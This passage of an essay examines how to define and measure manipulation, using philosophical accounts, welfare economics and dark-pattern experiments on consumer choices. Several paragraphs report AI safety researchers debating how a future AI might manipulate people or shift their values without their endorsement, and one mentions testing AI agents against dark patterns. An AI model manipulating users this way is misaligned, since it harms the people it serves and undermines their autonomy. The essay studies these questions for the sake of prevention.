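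The most modest response, suggested earlier, is to count worsening the state in which someone decides as only one way of manipulating them. The exit fee, the camping trip and Irving's lie then stop being counterexamples, because they can be manipulation of another kind. The casino, the seller and the doctor still bear on where this kind begins and ends, so the account still needs the changes made in response to them. The account also no longer defines manipulation in general, so a firm that passed its test could still be manipulating its customers in some other way.

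A more ambitious response is to add a deception condition. Someone would then manipulate a person either by deceiving them into a choice or by worsening the state in which they choose. The combined account covers the exit fee and Irving's lie. The words "into a choice" are meant to leave out Smith, but they may not, because he did want the passerby to move on. The account still misses the camping trip. It also needs a reason for grouping deceiving people with tiring them out. Irving's lie made Tonya choose better, so the reason can't be that both make people choose worse.

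The remaining response is to stop looking for strict conditions. Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" has *combinatorial vagueness*, meaning that several features bear on whether the word applies, but none is necessary or sufficient, and no rule determines which combinations are enough. Cohen supports this kind of view with a pair of examples. David truthfully tells Dina that she would meet useful people at a party, but he is really hoping that she will bring a friend he fancies. Cohen sees no manipulation if Dina had asked for his advice, but does see it if David approached her knowing that she was interested in him. We notice that it matters who started the conversation without learning this from a definition, and then decide how to apply the definition.

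Another chapter of Cohen's book, *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, therefore treats manipulation as a *cluster concept* with ten criteria. The more of them an influence meets, the more typical a case of manipulation it is. They include getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, a lack of transparency, acting for the influencer's own sake, making the target a pawn in a larger plan, and influencing people where they wouldn't expect it. The casino exploits a weakness for its own profit, but it is open about this, and people expect it of casinos. Irving gets into Tonya's head and hides what he is doing, but he does it for her sake. By these criteria, both are less typical than Iago, which seems right. Smith meets hardly any of the criteria.

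This fits ordinary usage better than any of the five accounts in the table. It is much less useful to someone who needs an answer, because it doesn't weight the criteria or set a score at which manipulation begins. Jongepier and Klenk also point out that if manipulative acts share no common element, there can't be a single moral reason against all of them. They don't think this makes the subject hopeless, and they adapt a remark by the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell that nobody can say exactly where a hill becomes a mountain, but geologists study mountains anyway.

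Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a full definition often matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is objectionable. In the casino, that feature is the effect of free drinks on the limit Maria set when she was sober. Researchers could measure that effect, and customers could object to it, without settling whether to call it manipulation.

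## By what standard is a choice bad?

To measure how free drinks affect Maria's betting, researchers would compare her bets with the €200 limit she set while sober. This treats her sober judgment as the standard for what she should spend. That seems fair, though the casino could reply that she was having a wonderful time by one in the morning, and that her limit was only a guess about how much she would enjoy herself.

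The situational account's third condition is that people tend to decide worse in the new state. Applying this condition requires a standard for "worse", and there are at least five: what the person wanted beforehand, what they later regret, what they would endorse after reflection, what is objectively good for them, and what the steerer thinks is good for them.

### Five standards

Earlier preferences are the easiest to measure. Researchers ask people for a plan, a spending limit or the most they would pay, then check whether they keep to it. In a transaction test, for instance, the experimenter knows what each option is worth to the participants before the participants see the interface. This standard works well for Ana, who decided at noon to cancel her subscription.

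Judging a choice by the person's earlier plan works less well for a man who advertises his late mother's piano for €500, then hears the buyer play it and can't part with it. He has dropped his plan, but he hasn't obviously chosen worse. Perhaps hearing the piano gave him new information, in which case the third condition doesn't apply, because it compares decisions made with the same information. But then the casino could say that Maria learned from her third gin how much she likes roulette. People can also make plans in a bad state, as when someone draws up a harsh diet the morning after a party. And most people have no plan for most of what they buy.

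Regret can serve as a standard even when the buyer had no prior plan. Researchers can ask buyers a week later whether they would undo the purchase if it cost nothing, or count how many return it. Jonas, who signed for solar panels after a run of night shifts, would presumably want to undo it by Sunday. But even a careful buyer may regret the panels after a cloudy summer. Researchers can account for such bad luck by comparing people who signed when exhausted with people who signed when rested, since a cloudy summer disappoints both groups alike.

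Comparing regrets doesn't help if the influence also affects what people regret. Janice's father made her feel so guilty about going to New York that she cancelled her trip. If she had gone anyway, she might have felt guilty throughout and wished she had stayed at home. By this standard, her father would have steered her towards the better choice. People also can't regret a loss they never notice, such as payments for a subscription they have forgotten.

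To find out what people endorse after reflection, researchers can give them more time and the arguments on both sides, then ask again. This gives a sensible answer about Ms Jackson, who refused a treatment because of how her doctor worded the odds. Given both wordings and a day to think, she would probably see that they describe the same treatment, and her decision then would be a better guide to what she wants. But somebody has to choose the conditions for reflecting, and she might decide differently after a day with a sister who distrusts doctors than after a day with the hospital's leaflets.

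Objective welfare covers things like health, savings and sleep. The simplest test is whether people pay more for one of two identical products. This standard can also count a man's choice as bad if he joins a sect, gives it his house and never regrets it. Its weakness is that people reasonably care about different things. If rested people take up mountaineering and exhausted people stay at home, a measure of physical safety implies that exhaustion improves their choices.

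Barnhill's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, includes a standard of this kind. On her definition, a manipulator makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are "typically" not in their self-interest, or likely not in their self-interest on that occasion. The word "typically" could help the situational account with the case of Irving, who keeps Tonya talking until she is too tired to drive to her abusive partner. Exhaustion usually makes people choose worse, even if it helped Tonya that night. But this depends on the comparison group. Among people tempted to return to an abusive partner late at night, being too tired to drive may typically be good.

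A final standard is the steerer's own opinion of the choice, which investigators can look for in his emails or in what he buys for his own family. A salesman who tells colleagues that only an idiot would take the extended warranty thinks his customers are choosing badly. But a steerer can be mistaken. A fanatic who deprives recruits of sleep for the good of their souls thinks they are choosing better than ever, and someone who believes a safe vaccine is poison and talks an enemy into taking it has helped him. The steerer's opinion is therefore better evidence of what he is guilty of than of how well anyone chose.

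Other theories of manipulation need a standard too, since anyone who holds a view like Renzo's has to decide which reasons count. In easy cases the choice of standard hardly matters. For example, cancelling is the better choice for Ana whether we judge by her plan, her regret the next morning or her considered opinion.

### When the same person chooses differently

Economists have tried to avoid the problem by looking only at what people choose. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start from the fact that someone may face the same options twice and choose differently. They describe each choice as a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options, given what the person knows. *d* is an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outside evaluator doesn't count as part of what the person gets. Examples include the time of choosing,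 the order of a list and which option is the default.

The evaluator then decides which pairs to trust as guides to the person's welfare. Bernheim and Rangel call the trusted pairs the *welfare-relevant domain*. Within that domain, option *x* is better than option *y* (written *x P\* y*) if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is also available.

Ana's options are to cancel or to keep paying. She cancels at noon and keeps paying at midnight. The method gives three possible results:

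- If both times count, neither option is better, because she sometimes chooses each.
- If only noon counts, cancelling is better.
- If only midnight counts, keeping the subscription is better.

The method has advantages. A series of improvements can never lead back to where it started, so nobody can exploit an evaluator who follows the method by leading him round in a circle. It also never overrules a choice within the domain. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other criterion with this second property draws fewer distinctions between options. When the evidence conflicts, the method leaves the conflict unresolved. In one of their examples, a shopper always picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Taking nothing may be best for him, or the thirty jars may have overwhelmed him, and we can't tell which from his choices alone.

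Bernheim and Rangel's framework is also useful for thinking about the states in which people make decisions, because it doesn't treat hunger as an ancillary condition. Hunger changes what food is worth to a person, so someone who buys a sandwich because she is hungry isn't making a mistake. But if she also fills her trolley with crisps for the following week, her present hunger is a poor guide to what she will want then. Tiredness works similarly. It makes a phone call tonight more unpleasant, which is a real reason for Ana to put it off until tomorrow, but it doesn't add to the value of another year of a subscription she never uses.

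Under the situational account, though, whether a choice is bad depends almost entirely on which conditions the evaluator sets aside. Bernheim and Rangel say that a theory covering every kind of choice would have to set some aside, for example situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". That is reasonable advice for an economist who already knows what manipulation is, but using it to define manipulation is circular. The firm manipulated Ana because she chose worse at midnight, she chose worse because midnight doesn't count, and midnight doesn't count because the firm was manipulating her. The firm could use the same reasoning to argue that a consumer magazine had manipulated her at noon.

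To avoid circular reasoning, we need a reason to distrust choices made at midnight that doesn't depend on Ana keeping the subscription or on who chose the hours. Bernheim and Rangel likewise want economists to state such judgments openly and, where possible, justify them by objective criteria. Researchers could check whether people at midnight misremember the price or make more mistakes on problems with known answers. They could also check whether people try to avoid deciding in that state, as shoppers do when they eat before going to the supermarket. Bernheim and Rangel's earlier model of addiction has this kind of independent support, from evidence about how cues affect the brain.

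Such evidence has limits, because tired people may do worse on a laboratory test and still make good decisions about their subscriptions. When strong feelings are involved, it can be unclear which state to distrust. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who prefers one option a day ahead and another when the moment comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because temptation hadn't yet set in. Others would trust the later one, on the grounds that people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them and overthink it at a distance.

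### Cinnamon rolls and the charge of paternalism

Economists usually presume that when two adults agree to a deal, both are better off. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller challenge this in their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*. They argue, according to Kling in *Phools and Their Money*, that markets naturally lead clever entrepreneurs to exploit other people's weaknesses. They use "phishing" to mean getting people to do what suits the phisherman but not the target. One of their opening examples is Cinnabon, a chain that sells iced cinnamon rolls.

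Econlib's *Phooey* (2015) quotes Kling's objection that nobody confuses Cinnabon's rolls with kale salad, so the chain's success doesn't rest on deception. He says that if Cinnabon is guilty of anything, it must be manipulation by smell and location, and he asks whether it is supposed to open its shops where nobody walks past. In its review of the book, the Independent Institute asks whether what is good for us is the same as what we really want, and whether every Cinnabon customer was deluded.

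These questions point to a serious charge of paternalism. A critic sees people buying something he thinks they shouldn't want, concludes that they chose badly, and looks for whoever made them do it. But the sale doesn't show whether a customer tried to resist the smell and failed or had been looking forward to a roll all morning. Tabarrok, in *Review of PHISHING FOR PHOOLS*, says it isn't news that the pastries are hard to resist or that people are sometimes foolish. If so, a foolish purchase is little evidence that anyone manipulated the buyer.

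The best reply is to judge choices by what the customers themselves said they wanted. Suppose 1,000 rail passengers say in the morning that they don't want a cinnamon roll that day. Half of them, chosen at random, walk past a shop that smells as usual, and the other half walk past it while a strong extractor fan is running. If 60 people in the first group buy a roll and only 20 in the second do, the smell caused about 40 purchases by people who had said they didn't want one. This result doesn't depend on the researchers' views on sugar, and the experiment excludes passengers who were already hoping for a roll.

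The reply is incomplete. Someone who tells a stranger with a clipboard that she won't be eating pastry may just be giving the respectable answer. A standard is more convincing when people have acted to hold themselves to it, as when a gambler asks a casino to ban him or a student buys software that blocks her favourite websites. The decision to trust the morning's answer over the afternoon's also needs independent support, as the judgment about midnight did in Ana's case.

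The standards people set for themselves also help with Kling's question about location. Any shop owner wants to be where people walk past, and most of those people may be glad the shop is there. It would be different if the chain found that it sold best to people who had sworn off sugar and were tired after work, and then moved its shops to catch them on the way home. Even that wouldn't show that the government should step in, and the Independent Institute is right to treat the case for regulation as a further question.

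### When the steering changes what people want

In the examples so far, people's earlier preferences have returned. By Sunday Jonas has slept, and he agrees with the man he was before his night shifts. Now suppose that Leo has never cared for gambling, but a betting app sends him free bets late in the evening for a year, until betting is his favourite hobby. He is now delighted that he downloaded the app, and if he reflects on whether it was good for him, he does so as someone who loves betting.

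His preferences from the previous January count against the app, but they would count just as much against a friend who had dragged him to the opera every month until he loved it. In both cases, a survey would find him reluctant at the start and enthusiastic at the end.

A comparison group doesn't show which standard to use, either. Researchers could give the app to 500 people like Leo and keep it from another 500. In December the first group might be glad to have it and the second glad to have avoided it, because each would be judging by preferences that the other lacks. Some models of recommender systems divide a user into an impulsive part and a reflective part, but that doesn't help if the steering has changed the reflective part too.

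Steven Byrnes works on the safety of future AI systems that would resemble the human brain, and he came to this problem because he wants such systems not to manipulate people. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he points out that a brainwashed person would by definition be very happy about it afterwards. So he thinks we should ideally judge an influence in advance.

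One standard he considers is idealised reflection, meaning the conclusions a copy of Leo would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. By this standard, people who push the real Leo towards those conclusions are counselling him, and people who push him away from them are manipulating him. If the copy would come to love opera and find betting a waste of evenings, the standard gives the answers most people would want.

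Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, but he has several doubts. Someone who thought for infinite time might go mad. The process might have no definite result, or one we wouldn't be happy with, and he wonders what share of people would arrive at true beliefs. He also has no idea how to train the kind of AI he studies to aim at something so abstract. Researchers who study manipulation today have a similar problem, since they can't interview the copy. Because the standard depends only on where people end up, Irving's lie to Tonya would count as counsel.

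### Whether counsel and manipulation really differ

Byrnes suspects there may be no precise difference between counsel and manipulation. People tend to say "counsel" when an interaction seems good to them and "manipulation" when it seems bad. He notes that people write books with titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People* but don't call them guides to manipulating people.

Byrnes also thinks that the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob tricks someone into pressing a button, we trace the act to Bob's will and treat the other person as his instrument. According to Byrnes, this picture treats a person's will as uncaused, when even our deepest desires depend on our biology and surroundings. The better someone can predict how a remark will change what you want, the less sense it makes to ask whether you or they are responsible for what you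 do next. He guesses that manipulation has no exact definition, or at least none that would help him build a safe AI.

The point about free will is the weaker part of the argument. One commenter replied that we can describe a deceiver without mentioning free will, as someone who causes another person to act on false beliefs in a way that serves the deceiver. The four conditions of the situational account don't mention it either. Most of the discussion under the post was about the harder problem, which is that people's goals are unsettled and other people can change them.

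Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, suggested in 2024 that an AI should avoid changing people's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied by separating what people want for its own sake from their plans for getting it. Telling someone that the shop is closed changes only a plan, while telling them harrowing stories about pigs may change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection. The distinction separates Ana, who still has the same goals after the midnight phone call, from Leo, whose goals change over the year. But it doesn't separate Leo's app from his friend with the opera tickets, and Harms regretted that his rule would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy.

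Another commenter proposed checking whether the result depends on the listener. A manipulator who wants everybody to buy pink ponies will find a way to make each person buy one, while the results of honest advice vary with the recipient. Researchers could test this by giving an adviser very different clients. But a good maths teacher also brings every pupil to the same answer, and the commenter acknowledged that helpful advice should sometimes lead people to agree.

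A related idea is for an adviser to have no stake in what people end up believing. Byrnes rejects it because he doesn't think anyone can explain something new and surprising without caring whether the listener understands. One reply was that an adviser could care whether people understand the arguments without caring whether they accept the conclusion. That seems to describe a decent teacher well, though understanding an argument and accepting it are often hard to separate.

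Several people thought that a precise definition wasn't necessary. One suggested telling an AI to avoid whatever its user would consider manipulation and to ask about borderline cases. But the user's judgment of what counts as manipulation could shift too. An AI that favoured pink ponies might lead a user to favour them too, through steps that never seemed manipulative at the time, even though the user would have objected if they had seen all the steps at the start.

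John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of AI safety, argued that a precise notion of manipulation probably exists. A mind that solves big problems by dividing them into smaller ones has to stop the part working on one problem from taking over the parts working on others. So any very capable mind must contain some rule against internal manipulation. He admitted that his argument doesn't show what the rule is. Byrnes answered that human minds aren't really made of separate parts like this, and that people keep their main goal at the back of their minds while they work on a detail.

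The most useful suggestion for measuring manipulation was to ask people in advance which changes in themselves they would trust. It builds on a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about how we should regard our own future opinions. We usually expect our later views to be better informed, so we have reason to defer to them now. But we don't expect this of views we will hold when drunk, or after someone has worn down our confidence in our own memory. Similarly, many people refuse heroin because they know they would enjoy it and want more, and they wouldn't trust that change in themselves.

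Leo could have said in January that he would trust whatever a year of opera did to his tastes, but not what a year of free bets at bedtime did. Researchers could record such answers before anyone downloads the app. The commenter who proposed this called the trustworthy changes "legitimate" and conceded that what makes them legitimate is still a big question. Approving a change in advance doesn't guarantee that it's legitimate. Another commenter noted that some people who agree to therapy later feel their therapist manipulated them. People can also be wrong to reject a change in advance. A man who grew up despising foreigners might say he wouldn't trust any change of heart he had while living among them.

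## Dark patterns: do they change choices or make them worse?

Experiments on dark patterns avoid some of these difficulties, since cookie banners rarely change people's values. But researchers still need to define what they are testing. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions from research papers, laws and regulators' reports, and found that many don't fit the designs they are supposed to cover. Several describe dark patterns as tricks, for example, but a website can keep asking people to turn on notifications without tricking them.

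Mathur and his colleagues sort the designs into two groups. Some change the *decision space*, which is the set of options people have and how hard each is to choose. One news site's cookie banner let readers accept tracking with one click but put the option to refuse behind seven screens. Other designs change the *flow of information* by giving people a false impression or by hiding or delaying facts they need. In an earlier survey of shopping sites, more than 40% of countdown timers either restarted when they ran out or had no effect on the offer.

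The deception and trickery accounts easily explain most designs that change the flow of information. A timer that restarts is a lie about a deadline, and a fee that appears only on the last page misleads people about the price until they get there. Some designs that change the decision space are covert, such as a decoy product included only to make another look like a bargain, and these fit the hidden-influence account. Others are open, such as a membership that people can start online but have to cancel by phone.

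Neither group clearly covers the state people are in when they choose. The closest design is "last minute consent", from a list by France's data protection authority, which means asking for people's data when they are in a hurry or impatient to finish. The website may leave their options and information unchanged and only pick a bad moment to ask. *Dark patterns in online shopping* (2022) does allow for people's state, because it defines dark patterns as steering people into decisions they might not make "if fully informed or under optimal conditions".

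### What a rise in sign-ups leaves open

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reported the first public experiment on how well dark patterns work. The researchers told a representative sample of Americans that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, which would be free for six months and then billed monthly. One group could decline easily, another had to get past mild dark patterns first, and a third had to get past aggressive ones. The plan did not exist, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

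In slides for California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) reports that 11% of people who saw the plain page kept the plan, compared with 26% of those who saw mild dark patterns and 42% of those who saw aggressive ones. If we count people who gave up partway through as declining, the last two figures fall to 25% and 37%. The aggressive version made people angry but the mild one did not, so a firm could use mild dark patterns to more than double its sign-ups without much backlash.

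This shows that dark patterns change what people do, but not that the extra customers chose badly. When an employer enrols its staff in a pension by default, far more of them end up with one, and many economists count that as a success. Perhaps some people in the mild group were better off with the plan and would have turned it down on the plain page out of habit. I doubt that many were, but we can't tell from the acceptance rates, because nobody measured what the plan was worth to them.

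### Counting choices against a person's own valuation

Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *The transaction test*, designed a method to fill this gap. It has four steps:

1. Find out how much a feature of a product is worth to someone, in money. Call this *M*.
2. Offer that person two versions of the product that differ only in the feature and the price. The difference in price is what the feature costs, *p*.
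3. Count the choice as an error if the person gives up a feature worth more than it costs, or pays for one worth less.
4. Give other people the same kind of choice on a plain page, and compare the error rates.

In symbols, *I*(*M*, *p*) is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A design fails the test if

average *I* on the tested page > average *I* on the plain page,

by more than chance would explain.

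Suppose Ana values keeping her data private at €4. A streaming package that protects her data costs €12, and one that sells it costs €10.50, so protection costs her €1.50. If she takes the cheaper package, she gives up something she values at €4 to save €1.50. She is €2.50 worse off by her own valuation, and *I*(4, 1.50) = 1. The standard is the person's earlier preference, measured in euros.

Bogliacino and colleagues point out that a design can change behaviour a great deal without making choices worse. In an invented example, a firm offers 1,000 customers a €2 discount if they give up data protection. For 700 of them, protection is worth less than €2, so they should accept, and the other 300 should refuse. If customers have to ask for the discount, 400 of the 700 never get round to it, which makes 400 errors. If the firm gives everyone the discount unless they object, all 700 get the deal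 they should take, but 200 of the other 300 never get round to objecting. The second design triples the number of people who give up protection, from 300 to 900, but halves the number of errors, from 400 to 200.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) used a browser extension to vary the cookie banners people saw as they browsed. They estimate that the best banner for consumers would have no dark patterns but would accept cookies by default. Regulators often treat such a default as a dark pattern, but it suits the many people who are willing to accept cookies and would rather not spend time deciding.

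The 200 customers who lost their data protection still have a fair complaint. The firm moved them from a deal that suited them to one that didn't, yet the design passes the test because it helped more people than it hurt. That may be a sensible rule for a regulator, but it is incomplete as a test of whether the firm manipulated any particular person.

### Hurry, dark patterns and a second chance

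Bogliacino and colleagues first tried the test on 7,430 people in Spain, Italy, Germany, Poland, Bulgaria and Sweden. Participants said how much data protection and four other features of an entertainment package were worth to them. Then they chose between a package that protected their data and one that sold it. Protection was always priced €2.50 below the value they had given. They earned €5 if their choice was consistent with that value and €0.50 if it wasn't.

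Some people saw a plain page. On others, a dark pattern favoured the package that sold their data:

- *Hidden information:* three dots replaced the line about data protection, and people had to click on them to read it.
- *Emotional label:* a blue label told people not to waste time looking for something to watch, and promised them personalised suggestions.
- *Label and picture:* the same label came with a picture chosen to suit an introvert or an extrovert.

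The researchers also varied how much time people took. They hurried half the participants with a 75-cent bonus that shrank every second and was gone after half a minute. They paid the rest 50 cents to write a short explanation of their choice. On average, the hurried group took 24 seconds and the unhurried group took 144. The table gives the share of people who chose against their own valuation.

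| | Plain page | Dark pattern | Dark pattern, then a chance to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 37.8% | 47.3% | 46.6% |
| Hurried | 45.5% | 50.9% | 48.6% |

In the unhurried group, dark patterns raised errors by about 9 points. Hidden information had the largest effect, at 12 points, followed by the label with a picture at 10 and the label alone at 6. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, so there is little evidence that matching the picture to someone's personality had much effect.

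The plain-page column matters most for the situational account. Hurried and unhurried people saw the same packages with the same information, but the hurried ones erred nearly 8 points more often. The account's third condition requires this kind of drop in how well people choose, and it happened here without anyone deceiving them or hiding anything.

But people in the unhurried group were paid to explain themselves, which may have made them unusually careful. Some of the gap could therefore come from good conditions in that group rather than bad conditions in the hurried one. A third group, with no time pressure and no explanation to write, would have helped separate the two.

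The other weakness is that people in the hurried group were paid to decide quickly, which shoppers facing a countdown clock usually aren't. An error cost them €4.50, so 8 extra errors per 100 people cost an average of about 35 cents per person. Someone who decided almost at once could keep a bonus of close to 75 cents. Some of them may have sensibly accepted a higher risk of error in return for the bonus, much as a nagged parent may sensibly buy a phone to get some peace.

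Dark patterns did less damage to people in a hurry, adding about 5 points instead of 9. We might expect the opposite if bad states make people easier to manipulate. Bogliacino and colleagues suspect that hurry and dark patterns mislead the same people. Each participant made only one choice, so a dark pattern couldn't do further damage to someone who would have picked the wrong package anyway because of time pressure.

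A simpler reason may also be that hurry mainly stops people reading, so a label has little effect on them. Hurried people who saw a dark pattern chose wrongly 51% of the time, and someone who picked one of the two packages without reading anything would be wrong half the time. If this explanation is right, time pressure would partly replace the dark pattern, and a firm that used both would waste some of its effort.

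The result fits poorly with a popular theory that dark patterns work by getting people to decide on impulse when they would otherwise have thought it over. On that theory, dark patterns should work best on hurried people, and a chance to reconsider should help. The researchers tested the second prediction by showing some participants a summary of the package they had picked and asking them to confirm or change it. Errors fell by less than 1 point in the unhurried group and about 2 in the hurried group, and neither change was statistically significant.

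For some people who had seen a personalised picture, the summary also included a statement that their data had been used to prepare the offer. This made almost no difference in the unhurried group. That is weak evidence against the idea that disclosure makes an influence harmless, because people saw the disclosure only after they had decided. The researchers had planned for at least 400 people in each group, so they could easily have missed an improvement of 2 or 3 points.

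The failed confirmation step isn't a serious problem for the situational account, because asking someone "are you sure?" doesn't change the state they're in. If Ana is exhausted at midnight, a second button makes her decide again while she's still exhausted. She needs to make the first decision in the morning instead.

### The same technique in both directions

The second experiment was smaller, with 409 people in Italy, but it removed one source of doubt because the researchers told people what data protection was worth to them instead of asking. Each participant received a random value for every feature and earned the total value of the package they chose minus its price. Everyone would earn more from the package that protected their data.

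On the plain page, 36% of people still chose the wrong package. When the page hid the data protection descriptions for both packages behind three dots, 79% chose the wrong one, and average earnings fell from 4.1 points to 2.9.

Carelessness alone can't explain a figure of 79%, because people who chose at random would be wrong only about half the time. A more likely explanation is that most participants didn't click on the dots, saw two packages that seemed to differ only in price, and took the cheaper one. That was a reasonable choice given the information they had. The page hadn't tired or flustered them, so the result doesn't support the situational account and gives little support to the idea that manipulation impairs reasoning.

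It does support accounts on which manipulators work by controlling what people know. But the hidden-influence account fits less well than it seems to. Anyone could see the dots, so the page hid a fact but not the influence itself. "Misleading omission" may be a better description, and the deception account can cover that if people assumed both packages treated their data the same way.

The other two pages in this experiment used the same technique to promote different packages. Both had a tag that began "Selected for you!", a coloured button for the promoted package, and bright formatting for the feature that made it attractive. When the page promoted the cheaper package, which sold people's data, 53% chose wrongly. When it promoted the package that protected their data, 21% did. After adjusting for details such as the order of the packages, the share who chose wrongly was 18 points higher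 on the first page than on the plain page, and 15 points lower on the second.

An experiment that measured only changes in behaviour would have flagged both pages. The transaction test flags only the first, and Bogliacino and colleagues call the second a "Bright Pattern". They see this distinction as the main advantage of their method, since a regulator could stop harmful designs without discouraging helpful ones.

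Philosophers who judge manipulation by its process would see less difference between the two pages. The coloured button encouraged people to stop thinking about the alternative whichever package it favoured, so the pages seem equally manipulative on Sunstein's definition. The label "Selected for you!" was also false on both pages, because nobody had chosen either package with the participant in mind. By contrast, the situational account gives the same result as the transaction test. If we count a change in attention as a change in someone's deciding state, both pages changed that state, but only one made people choose worse.

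Mathur and colleagues describe a similar split among critics of dark patterns. Some object that the designs make people worse off, and they need a baseline to measure the loss against. Others object that the designs interfere with people's decisions, which could be true even when the outcome is good. The experiment shows that the two objections can lead to different judgments about real web pages, not only about Irving and Tonya, but it can't settle which objection is right.

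The helpful page was also less successful than its error rate suggests. The people who saw it earned only slightly more than those who saw the plain one, and the difference could easily have been chance. Errors cost some people more than others, so the page may mostly have prevented those that cost little. It helped only because the experimenters had made data protection worth more than its price for everyone. In a real market, some customers would care little about their data, and the same button would lead them to overpay. Whether a page helps therefore depends on who visits it. Bogliacino and colleagues suggest that a regulator could estimate what real customers want, or run the test with several mixtures of preferences.

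### How much weight the test can bear

More than a third of people made an error on the plain pages, which is a lot for a choice between two packages. One reason may be that the final instruction was to select the package they preferred, with no reminder of how they would earn money, so some may have chosen what they would buy at home. Because everyone saw the same instruction, this doesn't explain the differences between pages, but it is a good reason not to treat 38% or 79% as the share of ordinary customers who choose badly.

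The measure is also crude because it counts a ten-cent mistake the same as a five-euro mistake. A policy brief from the Paris School of Economics (2025) describes an alternative in which participants buy made-up products with known values, and the damage an interface does is the amount of money they lose because of it. In the brief's example, a large rectangle is worth €3, a label with the letter C adds €1.50, and the price is €2.30, so a buyer earns €2.20. Bogliacino and colleagues similarly compared earnings in their second experiment.

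Assigning values to participants makes it clear which choices are errors, but participants may not guard assigned preferences as carefully as their own. In the first experiment, participants gave their own values, but about a quarter chose the top of the scale, "5 euros or more", so we don't know exactly how much protection was worth to them. Results from both methods point the same way, which is reassuring.

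Both experiments were also about privacy, where people are known to be inconsistent. Bogliacino and colleagues ran another laboratory experiment using gambles for real money. People first showed how they traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, then chose between gambles on pages with or without dark patterns. The error rate without dark patterns was again about 37%, but dark patterns added only 4 percentage points. The researchers couldn't test hidden information in this setting, so the smaller increase doesn't show that privacy is a special case.

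Unlike a single choice, the series of gambles showed whether people improved with practice. Their error rate fell from 41% to 33% on plain pages but stayed at about 40% with dark patterns. When two options were worth nearly the same to someone, the error rate was 45% with either design. When one option was clearly better, and the choice therefore mattered more, people made errors 38% of the time with dark patterns and 32% without.

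Finally, the test assumes that a web page doesn't change what people want. That seems safe for three dots. As Bogliacino and colleagues say, a site that sneaks luggage into a booking isn't trying to persuade anyone to want luggage. But the assumption would be a bad one for Leo's betting app, which made him love betting by giving him free bets for a year. By December his choices would match his valuations very well, so the test wouldn't detect the app's influence.

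### Who is susceptible

Luguri and Strahilevitz found that mild dark patterns worked better on people with less education, which might suggest protecting only particular groups. More recent experiments give less support to that approach, although *A Systematic Review of User Experiments on the Effects of Dark Patterns* (Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty, 2026) still calls the evidence about real-world effects "diffuse".

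In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a website for an invented investment product and asked people in Britain to review it. After the review, a pop-up invited them to invest at least £10. With a neutral pop-up, 49% clicked to proceed to payment. The share was 70% when the "reject" button was a faint grey, 61% when people had to get past two screens with no way to decline, and 55% when the wording shamed them for refusing.

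Neither income nor education clearly affected how well the dark patterns worked. Age had a small effect: older people were somewhat more susceptible to the grey button and the shaming, but less susceptible to the screens with no way to decline, perhaps because they were more patient. The education result conflicts with Luguri and Strahilevitz's earlier finding, which might be because their participants had to opt out of a plan that would bill them months later, while Zac and colleagues' participants had to opt in and expected to pay at once.

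The payment page, like the confirmation box, gave people a second chance. Far fewer people went on to choose an amount to invest (8% of those who had seen the neutral pop-up and 15% of those who had seen the grey button). Zac and colleagues conclude that an extra step weakens dark patterns, which are therefore most dangerous on sites that already have people's card details. The effect did weaken in percentage points, as the gap between the two groups shrank from 22 to 7.

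The grey button had a larger proportional effect at the payment stage, though, where it nearly doubled the number of buyers. About 16% of those who accepted the neutral offer went on to choose an amount, compared with 21% of those who accepted after seeing the grey button. If the grey button had mostly drawn in people who didn't want to invest, we would expect a larger share of them to drop out at payment. The payment page seems to have put off most people in both groups. Nobody measured what the investment was worth to each person, so we can't say whether those who went ahead were making a mistake.

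Another experiment, reported in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* (Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people can protect their privacy when they try. The researchers built a fake streaming service and recruited more than 1,700 American adults to sign up. Signing up involved six privacy choices, according to *Dark Patterns*, a University of Chicago Law School article about the research. Half the participants chose as they normally would, and the researchers told the other half to protect their privacy as much as possible.

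The instruction sets a standard much like the assigned values in the transaction test. Anyone in the second group who agrees to share data has failed at the task, whatever their own views on privacy. Dark patterns such as extra clicks and pre-selected options still got many of them to share more. The patterns worked on people of all incomes, ages and education levels, and on both men and women. Nagging had a separate effect, which matters for the dispute about open pressure because someone who sees the same request for the third time knows what they are being pushed to do.

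These findings fit the idea that people's vulnerability depends on their circumstances as well as on who they are. In Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment, a shrinking bonus raised errors by nearly 8 points among the half of participants randomly assigned to it. But Zac and colleagues didn't vary people's states, and none of the experiments here compares the effect of a bad state with the effect of being poor or old.

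Researchers have also begun to test AI agents that use websites on people's behalf, and these tests face the same measurement problem. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) covers 16 dark patterns, including countdown timers and claims that a product is nearly sold out. To count as avoiding the timer, a shopper has to buy a product without one. That is a fair test if the products are otherwise equally good. But if the product with the timer is the better buy, a shopper who ignores the timer and compares the products carefully will count as having fallen for it.

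## Recommender system audits: do feeds put people in worse states for choosing?

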